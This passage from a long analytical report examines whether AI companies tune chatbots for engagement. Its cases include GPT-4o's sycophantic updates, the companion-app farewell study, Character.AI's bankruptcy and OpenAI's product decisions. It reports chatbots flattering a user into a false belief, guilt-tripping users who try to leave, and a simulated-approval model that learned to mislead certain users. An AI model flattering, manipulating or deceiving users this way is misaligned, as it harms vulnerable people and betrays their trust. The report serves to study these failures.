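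In the first week, Brooks reached the limits of the free version and bought a $20 monthly subscription. His case shows how flattery can bring in money directly, though one customer can't show how often it does. When the reporters gave parts of the conversation to two other companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked for the next reply, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Brooks finally stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to Gemini in a new conversation and it put the chance that he was right at close to zero.

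### The users who wanted it back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Stanford psychiatrists and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 came out. In an online question-and-answer session with Altman, many users complained that the new model was dumber and asked for the old one back. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, and Altman said the company would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it.

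Free users, the large majority, got no such choice. This fits a company worried about losing subscription revenue, but it also fits one short of computing power that would rather not run an old model for everyone.

But OpenAI kept GPT-4o out of some of the conversations where its warmth posed the most risk, even though subscribers were paying for access to it. In late September, users noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects with GPT-4o. Turley said publicly that this was a safety measure. Some furious users started a petition against the practice, but OpenAI kept it.

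By mid-October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose among personalities, and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

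The 5% goal sounds modest next to ChatGPT's earlier growth of 60%, from 500 million weekly users in April to 800 million by the autumn. Either growth had slowed sharply or OpenAI wanted 5% more than it already expected, and the Times report leaves unclear which. OpenAI also missed a separate target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

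By October, OpenAI had withdrawn one flattering model, studied the harm, and built a safer replacement. In the "Code Orange," the head of the product then described the replacement's weak appeal as an urgent problem. He may not have wanted the flattery back, since a model can be both safe and pleasant to talk to. But his reasoning shows that usage remained a leading measure of success even after the company had seen how this measure could mislead.

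### The final withdrawal

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more of what its fans liked. OpenAI wrote that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, confirms that GPT-4o was removed on the announced date. OpenAI dropped the GPT-5.1 models less than a month later, so GPT-4o was not the only model it retired quickly.

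Campaigners objected to the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and free users couldn't choose it at all. The objection is fair. If about one user in twelve paid, as in late 2026, 0.1% of all users would be roughly 1.2% of subscribers. That is still a small share, but with hundreds of millions of users, it probably means several hundred thousand people a day.

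Far fewer people took part in the protests. A petition from April 2025 to keep the model passed 20,000 signatures after the announcement and had 23,930 by October 2026, according to 量子位. Some users posted proof that they had cancelled their subscriptions. On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with several hundred paper cranes and messages about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

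Later campaigns asked for less. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that others could run it. The coalition wanted the version from March 2025, the month of GG. It asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights if it would not publish them.

Other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through the API after February. OpenAI planned to switch off the oldest version on October 23. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a web-design site, gives January 14, 2027, as the end date for API access.

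The protests over GPT-4o may have had causes other than its flattery. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported in November that users also protested when OpenAI set a retirement date for that much later model. Some called the change painful and considered its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior. People get used to a model's manner and build habits around it, whether or not it flatters them. GPT-4o's users also lost a creative tool, and OpenAI mentioned in its notice that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model.

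### Is ChatGPT still sycophantic?

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before every launch and to let behavior problems block a release. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that it made progress, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that newer models overall were more sycophantic than older ones. But OpenAI was still removing attention-seeking habits almost a year after the rollback, when it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and promised fewer teasers.

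Few public scores are available for the GPT-6 models, and users disagree about the models. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but its reporter got a better impression from five informal attempts to draw out flattery. Five attempts by one person can't establish much about a product with more than a billion users. They are particularly unlikely to reveal the gradual increase in agreement that Brooks experienced over three weeks.

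Testing each new version in long conversations with realistic users would give better evidence, as GPT-5's record suggests. GPT-5 handled single alarming messages well, and the MIT researchers who had worked with OpenAI found it much improved in simulated mental health crises. But it still did poorly when people said they felt addicted to a chatbot.

### Mistake, haste or managing by usage?

OpenAI's employees mostly described the April update as a technical error. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design, wrote that it launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. The details support their account, since several changes that looked harmless combined badly, the result broke OpenAI's own rules, and the company fixed it in days.

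An error of this kind explains why HH was so extreme. It doesn't explain GG, which had become too flattering a month earlier, before OpenAI added the new thumbs-up signal. One bad mixture can't easily explain two consecutive updates that moved in the same direction. The decision to launch wasn't a technical error either, because the testers had already raised their doubts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specializes in post-training, likewise called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem" in his newsletter post *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025).

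Another explanation is that OpenAI rushed. Four former technology officials from US agencies collected the evidence in a Georgetown Law brief. OpenAI had dissolved one of its main safety teams in May 2024, and a departing leader wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February and April 2025, it released two products before publishing their safety reports. Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing.

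This is good evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but much of it concerns a different kind of safety. The dissolved team worked on controlling future systems far more powerful than GPT-4o, and a safety report on a research tool would not have revealed flattery in a chatbot. Haste may explain why OpenAI's work on a sycophancy test was still unfinished in April. It explains the launch less convincingly, since OpenAI took the time to run an A/B test and a vibe check, then followed the A/B test over the vibe check. It might have made the same choice with another month and more data.

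Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until a failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, reviewed Brooks's conversations for the Times. "Users tend to like the models telling them that they're great," she said of the flattery, "and so it's quite easy to go too far in that direction." Although Toner is a well-known critic of OpenAI, she did not blame haste, and her explanation would apply to any company that trains on what users like, whether it is careful or hurried.

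One view is that the flattery was a predictable result of managing a product by how much people use it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). OpenAI rejects the charge. Andrea Vallone, who led its safety research, told the Times that the company optimizes for retention, not engagement, meaning it wants people to return regularly but not to stay for hours.

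The distinction is real, but it would not have prevented the April update. HH's reported advantage was that people came back to it daily, so it did well on the measure Vallone described as healthier. A retention target may discourage a company from building a product that keeps people up all night, but it doesn't discourage flattery if flattered people keep coming back.

The quick rollback is the best evidence against this view. If OpenAI cared only about usage, it would have kept a version that had won its A/B test. Instead, it withdrew that version after a weekend, admitted fault and published an unusually detailed account of the failure. GPT-5 is further evidence, since it launched with a less warm manner that some paying customers disliked.

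The strength of this evidence depends on usage figures that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI was watching usage that weekend, and if it fell, a company that cared only about usage would also have withdrawn HH. If usage was still rising, the rollback was a real sacrifice. In either case, the publicity was bad enough to threaten future growth. OpenAI also went back only as far as GG, which users had not rejected in the same way.

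Steven Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, said in an interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *How AI chatbots keep you chatting* that companies want people to use their products, so if users like sycophancy, companies have an indirect incentive to supply it. He added that things users like "in small doses" can lead to behavior they dislike. A company guided by usage would then reduce flattery to the amount its customers enjoy. This matches most of what OpenAI did. It removed HH, kept GG, brought GPT-4o back for subscribers who missed it, and later added warmth settings to its successors.

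OpenAI's return to usage goals strengthens the case. Although the company had blamed the April update on users' clicks, Turley set a target for daily users in October. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and called for "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on those signals and could now benefit from them.

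He may have been right. The clicks are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company with a good test for sycophancy can use them more safely than one without. The three explanations are also more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest. A technical error made HH extreme, and haste may have left OpenAI without a test for it, but the decision to trust the users' response over the testers' objections came from how the company measured success. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such objections "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", but it has not published an example of a popular version it held back for this reason.

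## What do companion apps optimize for?

People open companion apps for companionship, so if the pursuit of profit makes AI products charming, the effect should be strongest there. OpenAI's staff could argue about how much charm ChatGPT needed, because people open it for help with something. Companion apps also show what can happen to a business that has plenty of engagement and little else to sell.

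### Selling a relationship

A companion app gives the user a character whose name, looks and manner stay the same from day to day. Memory lets the character ask on Tuesday how Monday's job interview went. Notifications can arrive as messages from the character, so a reminder to open the app looks like a friend getting in touch.

Luka's app Replika gives each user a single companion. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) lists memory, emotional mirroring and "gamification loops that penalize absence" among its features, and reports that roughly half of users made their companion a romantic partner. Luka charged for the romantic option, which was included in a subscription of about $70 a year, Reuters reported in March 2023. Reuters also reported that 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users paid. That is one in eight, a higher share than ChatGPT's one in twelve in late 2026.

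That same year, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app. Users called their companions "lobotomized". Some reported grief like that after a breakup, or suicidal thoughts. Luka soon restored the feature for existing customers, much as OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back for subscribers.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examined conversations between simulated users and paid Replika accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7%, while anger, annoyance and remorse each appeared in fewer than 1%. Curious replies often give users a reason to write back, but people also want curiosity from a good listener.

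A flat subscription brings in no extra money when users chat longer, but some apps charge for chatting itself. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on how much they could chat, which the study treats as a way to make money from interaction. Such a limit lets an app charge users when they most want a reply.

Companion apps can also use time spent to attract investors, long before they earn much from users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users could talk to thousands of characters, many written by other users. In March 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1 billion. According to Liu Jia's *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Character.AI said at the time that its characters had received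 more than 2 billion messages, half of them in the previous month. By outside estimates that year, people also spent longer on its website than on ChatGPT's. The company did not make revenue a priority until 2025, so its early investors were paying for attention they hoped would later produce income.

### Saying goodbye

Many companion apps have sessions as long as those of video games yet lose many of their users over time, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). (Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is not the Character.AI founder.) The paper examines the moment when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

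The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who made small talk for four exchanges and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers sorted the replies to the goodbye. A reply counted as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back.

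| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's summary describes these as "1,200 real farewells", but the apps were real, not the farewells, and the average excludes the 200 goodbyes to Flourish. Someone who has talked to the same companion for months may also get different replies than a stranger who leaves after four messages would.

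Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take its clean record as support for the idea that an app's purpose shapes its behavior. One app is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a companion app can politely let users leave.

The ranking of the other five apps doesn't match what is known about their makers' aims. Chai, which had openly trained its chatbot to keep users, had the lowest rate of the five. On Character.AI, some of the clinging may come from possessive characters that users wrote because they enjoy them. Replika's 31% is harder to explain that way, since Luka designs the companion.

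The researchers then tested whether the replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then stop or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, imagined they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
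|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people answered the others. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. One person wrote "You can't stop me", which a dashboard that counts messages would record as engagement.

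A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the teaser with a neutral reply after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The teaser worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it doesn't depend on any real attachment. ChatGPT used the same device in its answer about wolf cuts.

The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. This seems to come from the number of messages, which started at less than a quarter of a message per person. Time spent rose about sixfold, by 82 seconds, which is about 1% of the two hours a day that Character.AI has said its users spend on the app.

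Whether these replies are good for business depends mostly on whether people come back, which none of the experiments measured. The answers about quitting suggest that guilt and force would drive customers away. The teaser, which kept people longest, made them no more likely to say they would quit. But the neutral reply in that experiment was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", so the teaser might have looked worse compared with a friendlier goodbye.

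These results also suggest that companies had not tuned their farewells carefully. A company that tested replies on its users would probably have settled on teasers and dropped the guilt. In the audit, only 15.5% of the manipulative replies were teasers. Another 21% claimed that leaving would hurt the character, and 13% used physical restraint, two of the tactics that put people off most. The manipulative replies seem to be a by-product of training chatbots on romance and drama that the companies didn't bother to remove, rather than a carefully optimized retention tool.

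The audit covered only what the characters wrote. A later paper, *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), also evaluates the apps' features and design, drawing on research into the tricks mobile games use to keep people playing.

### Telling people that things are bad

A companion app could also keep people talking by persuading them that they need support. *Sweet Little Lies* models how much an emotional-support chatbot could gain this way and what would limit it.

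In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 users were in a bad state. If the number is 30 instead, and users still stay only when they think they are at least 50% likely to be in a bad state, the same strategy misleads 30 of the 70 users who are fine (43%). Engagement is then 60%, compared with 30% for an honest chatbot.

If *p* is the share of users in a bad state, and a user stays once the probability of being in one reaches *x*, the chatbot can mislead a share of the others equal to *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)/*x*, and total engagement is *p*/*x*. Lying accounts for only half of the 60%, because the 30 users in a bad state would stay with a chatbot that always told the truth. *Sweet Little Lies* gives the same formulas but assumes that nobody would stay with such a chatbot, so it describes the gain as a rise from zero.

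Under the formula, when 20 users in 100 are in a bad state, the chatbot can mislead a quarter of the rest, and when 40 are, it can mislead two-thirds. An app that attracts lonely or distressed people can therefore deceive a larger share of the users who are fine.

People usually have some idea of how they are doing, and this protects them. If a user's own impression is right three times out of four, the strategy in the paper can mislead only 10 of the 70 users who are fine, and engagement falls to 40%. (The paper's formula for this case would give 20%, which is less than honesty would achieve. It contains an algebra mistake.)

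This theoretical model assumes that the chatbot has access to each user's state and that its developer cares only about engagement. It isn't evidence that any real app behaves this way. But a developer wouldn't have to plan the deception. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out the few users whose approval it could gain by misleading them.

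### Companions from companies in the race

Unlike Luka, xAI and Meta train frontier models, so their companions are better evidence of what companies in the race want.

xAI added two companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, one of them an anime girlfriend, according to news coverage cited in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). Press reports at the time described an affection score that rose as the user talked to the girlfriend, Ani, and unlocked more sexual behavior. xAI offered the characters first to paying subscribers. The design clearly rewards people for continuing to talk, and access to it was something xAI could sell.

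xAI's reasons are less clear. Musk predicted on X that AI companions would raise the birth rate, which is neither a profit motive nor a plan to win a race. An outsider might infer that he wanted subscription revenue, publicity, or money for training the next Grok. The companions don't settle the matter, partly because they were cheap to make. xAI already had the language model, and it needed only an animated character, a voice and a set of instructions. A company that cared only about being first could afford that as a sideline. It would be more revealing if xAI had delayed a training run to improve Ani. OpenAI announced plans for erotic chat the same autumn and later shelved them, so companies in the race don't all judge such features to be worth having.

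Meta's aims are better documented. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors were training Meta's customizable chatbots to message users first, and that the project's guidelines listed re-engagement and retention as goals. Meta said the chatbots would follow up only with people who had sent at least five messages, and only within 14 days. Meta's researchers have also published two accounts of tuning chatbots for engagement, one on heart reactions and the other *CharacterFlywheel*.

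Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and in October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads and posts they see. This is close to what Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism would predict, but it is still an inference that Meta built its companions to help sell ads. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has given a kinder explanation, that people have fewer friends than they want and AI might make up some of the difference. Both explanations could be true, since a company can meet a real need and sell ads at the same time.

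Meta's willingness to take risks to make its chatbots livelier is harder to attribute to kindness. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Such conversations do not improve a model's ability to reason or write code. But the rule also shows a failure of oversight, and one rule in a long document may not reflect what senior managers wanted.

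In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, xAI, Character.AI and four other companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with their companions. Sworn answers and internal figures would be much better evidence of the companies' aims than the design of their characters is.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

In 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14 after an intense romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) accused the company of designing chatbots to keep children "endlessly engaged" and cited reports that users spent more than two hours a day with the chatbots, a figure that had made the company attractive to investors.

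Other families sued over sexual content, self-harm and suicide. Kentucky also sued, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and both founders as defendants. Character.AI settled five of the families' cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent. Because those cases were settled, no jury decided how far the chatbots were to blame.

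In October 2025, Character.AI began restricting users under 18, and over several months it ended their access to open-ended chat. They could still make stories and videos with the characters. This was a sacrifice for a company that sold conversation, but it came a year after Garcia's lawsuit and under pressure from regulators.

### Two hours a day, 44 cents a month

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, then gave the court a sworn account of its finances, which shows unusually clearly what engagement earned. The 2026 figures for users and revenue below are from Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026), and the computing costs are from 404 Media's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The previous chief executive gave reporters the 2025 figures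 for users and revenue, according to Liu.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | Over 20 million | About 12 million |
| Average time per user | 75 minutes a day | 120 minutes a day |
| Revenue | About $2.5 million a month | $5.3 million in August |
| Spending on computing | $10 million a month | $7 million a month, January to August |

The average user seems to have become more engaged as the company failed, but the two figures for time may not be comparable. Garcia was already citing more than two hours a day in 2025. Rijo also notes that it's unclear from the court filing whether the company measured use before or after it barred minors from open-ended chat. If the increase is real, it could be because lighter users left.

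In August 2026, Character.AI earned about 44 cents per monthly user and spent about 58 cents on computing for each one. If users averaged two hours a day, it earned less than a cent per hour of conversation. Most software companies can serve another hour of use for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to generate every reply, so the people who used Character.AI most cost it the most to serve.

The company tried to make money from users' attention by introducing ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Monthly ad revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, and monthly subscription revenue grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million. To reduce computing costs, the company stopped building its own models from scratch and adapted ones that others had released. It was still losing $8–9 million a month in August.

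### Did engagement fail to pay, or did the lawsuits win?

Character.AI told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

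Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, and the company never earned more than $5.3 million in a month. Even without legal fees, it would have lost at least $4 million a month.

Beyond the legal bills, the lawsuits pushed the company to give up its younger users, and Rijo reports that they also scared off investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors expect the losses to end. Character.AI's revenue had roughly doubled in a year while its computing costs fell by 30%, a trend that investors might have financed if nobody had been suing. The company still had $59.4 million in cash when it filed, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026), enough for about seven more months at its current losses. Weak revenue made the company dependent on investors, and the prospect of further liability probably drove them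 away.

Companionship could still be a profitable business despite Character.AI's bankruptcy. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Character.AI can't have accounted for much more than a tenth of that, so customers are clearly willing to pay other companies for companionship, though those companies have computing bills too and may not be making a profit. The bankruptcy does show that hours of use are a poor measure of income when each hour costs money to provide. A company that wanted profit and understood its costs would aim for users who pay and return, and wouldn't care much how long each visit lasted.

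### What the bidders paid for

Disney ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters in September 2025. A year later, Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of the company's technology. Smirks and Pangs, a new company owned by a fund of the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, bid for the app itself.

The sale of Character.AI included its users' conversations. Attorneys general from 42 states tried to block the sale, saying the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million. By the end of the auction in early December, it had raised its bid to more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai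 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that was in cash, and a Delaware court was due to consider the deals on December 7 and 8, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

The winning bid equaled about six months of the app's revenue, or less than $3 for each monthly user. In August 2024, Google had agreed to pay about $2.7 billion, more than 80 times the bid, to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Much of that gap is due to the bankruptcy and the lawsuits, since buyers pay less for an app that loses money and might bring new legal trouble. But Google didn't acquire the companion app even when it was thriving, and it put Shazeer to work on Gemini, its own frontier model.

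## Is engagement sought for profit, or to pay for stronger models?

Google paid for Character.AI's founders and technology but not for its app, which is what a company racing for capability might do. Defenders of the race-to-capability model can also explain why other companies pursue users so eagerly. Users bring in revenue, investors and training data, all of which can help a company build a stronger model. A company that wanted only to win the race might therefore make its chatbot charming, but it would stop once this no longer helped it win.

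This reply is strong because frontier models are expensive. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for OpenAI's computing costs in 2025. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.1 billion, according to The Daily Upside, and it also had to pay its staff. (The $20 billion often quoted for 2025 is an annualized rate, not the year's actual revenue.) A lab without a popular product would need very patient investors or a rich owner.

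### What users contribute

OpenAI's revenue and computing power have grown together. From 2023 to 2025, its computing power rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts and its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, according to a blog post by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described in ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*. That works out to roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years.

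The figures would look much the same whether revenue was paying for computing power or computing power was producing revenue. Friar emphasized the second, writing that more computing power would have brought "faster customer adoption and monetization", as The American Bazaar reported. On her account, chips are a way to earn money. The race model applies only if companies seek money in order to buy chips. Both can be true at once, and as finance chief of a company that needs investors, Friar has an obvious reason to stress the returns.

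Users also help a company raise money long before they pay for anything, because investors who expect revenue from them later will pay for chips now. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030, assuming its products reach 2.75 billion weekly users.

The argument that companies seek engagement to get training data is weaker, at least when the engagement comes from a model's charm. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between answers, daily use reportedly rose a lot but reasoning scores hardly moved. A programmer's session is probably more useful for making models more capable, because the programmer can check whether the code runs. A company that wanted data for the race would have more reason to attract people with hard problems than people who enjoy praise.

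### Telling a means from an end

A company that wants engagement to help it build stronger models looks different from one that wants it for profit only when a consumer product and a research project need the same engineers or chips.

Even then, a company racing for capability might put the product first for a while. Suppose a lab has 104 weeks of research left with its current chips, and it stops all research for 8 weeks to improve its chatbot. It will finish sooner than if it hadn't stopped, provided the extra revenue buys enough chips to do the remaining research in less than 96 weeks. If research speeds up in proportion to computing power, that takes about 8% more chips. A lab with only 24 weeks left would have to finish in under 16, which takes 50% more chips.

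A company racing for capability should therefore lose interest in its products as it nears the finish, unless it has spare staff and chips, while a company that wants profit has no reason to. Outsiders can't easily observe this difference because they don't know how close a company thinks it is to the finish, but its long-range plans can help show which goal it has. A lab that expects to win the race in 2028 has little use for advertising revenue in 2030, except as a promise to persuade investors now.

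Reinvestment doesn't show whether a company seeks engagement for profit or to pay for stronger models. A company that puts every dollar into its next model may be racing, but Marx's profit-seeking capitalist also reinvests his gains.

### The "code red"

In early December 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and declared a "code red". Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. Altman wanted staff to pause side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for eight weeks and improve the chatbot, partly through "better use of user signals".

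Schechner and colleagues describe a divide inside OpenAI between people who want popularity with consumers and people who want great research. They interpret the memo as Altman siding with popularity and suggesting that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of artificial general intelligence to survive. If OpenAI did pause that pursuit to win back users, that would be strong evidence against a pure race model.

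But the projects OpenAI is known to have delayed were not research of that kind. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, names advertising as one of them, alongside the reports about Sora. The published accounts don't describe OpenAI taking chips away from a stronger reasoning model. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red as a push to improve the models faster and talked at length about business customers. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which it promoted mainly for professional work.

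The delay to advertising is also evidence against a simple profit motive, since few projects could have brought in money more directly. But a company seeking long-term profit might also have delayed ads, because they annoy people and ChatGPT was at risk of losing users to Google. The delay was also short, as OpenAI announced its advertising plans on January 16.

So the memo shows that Altman considered ChatGPT's popularity more important than a video app and a few weeks of ad sales, but not that he considered it more important than capability. The memo fits the coordination-failure account at least as well, because a rival's success prompted OpenAI to return to a kind of training that had already caused it trouble.

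### What OpenAI gave up in March 2026

Less than four months later, OpenAI turned away from several consumer products. In the last week of March, it announced it would close Sora, whose app had gone viral after launching the previous September. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

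Sora used a great deal of computing power relative to the revenue it earned. By dropping it, OpenAI also gave up a licensing deal with Disney and an accompanying planned investment of $1 billion, though no money had yet changed hands. Sora had attracted many users and much publicity, so a company that valued engagement for its own sake would have had good reason to keep it.

OpenAI's closure of Sora fits the view that companies seek engagement to pay for stronger models, since OpenAI said it would move resources to robotics and autonomous software agents, which both need capable models. But a company that wanted profit would also have closed Sora if it was losing money. Sora was also never purely entertainment, since in 2024 OpenAI had presented its video models as a step toward simulating the physical world.

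That week OpenAI also shelved "adult mode", which would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had announced it in October 2025 for that December, but OpenAI had already postponed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting, describes several objections. Engineers found that training on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

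OpenAI's own advisory board on well-being had opposed the feature unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Its age-checking system took about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million children and teenagers. (The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10%.)

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, the pressure to earn a return stopped a feature that would probably have increased engagement. If the employees' and advisers' objections mattered most, neither profit nor the race explains the decision very well. OpenAI said publicly that it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment first, which is compatible with either explanation.

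At the end of the same week, OpenAI announced that advertising revenue in ChatGPT had reached an annual rate of $100 million after two months. The company dropped a popular app that lost money and a risky feature with limited prospects, but kept expanding advertising, which was bringing in income.

The shift toward business also had commercial causes. Bloomberg, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business software. It also said that OpenAI had trouble keeping subscribers. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), Friar replied that the company was beating its plan "at the highest level", though she would not say it had hit every target.

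The shift seems to have worked. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's business revenue more than doubled between July and late September. OpenAI also added more consumer revenue in those three months than in all of 2025.

### What an extra message costs

Whether a company wants people to chat more depends on how it charges them. The model processes the conversation so far to write each reply, so a message late in a long chat usually costs the company more than the first one. The company can reduce this work by storing earlier results or by limiting how much of the conversation the model processes. ChatGPT's limit in January 2026 was 16,000 tokens (word fragments) for free users, 32,000 on two of the cheaper plans and 128,000 on the expensive Pro plan, according to Willison (2026).

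AI companies rarely publish the cost of a message, so the table uses an invented cost of one cent. It compares a light user, who sends 100 messages a month, with a heavy user, who sends 2,500. The $20 subscription matches the price of ChatGPT Plus, and the other prices are hypothetical.

| How the company charges | Monthly profit from the light user | Monthly profit from the heavy user |
|---|---|---|
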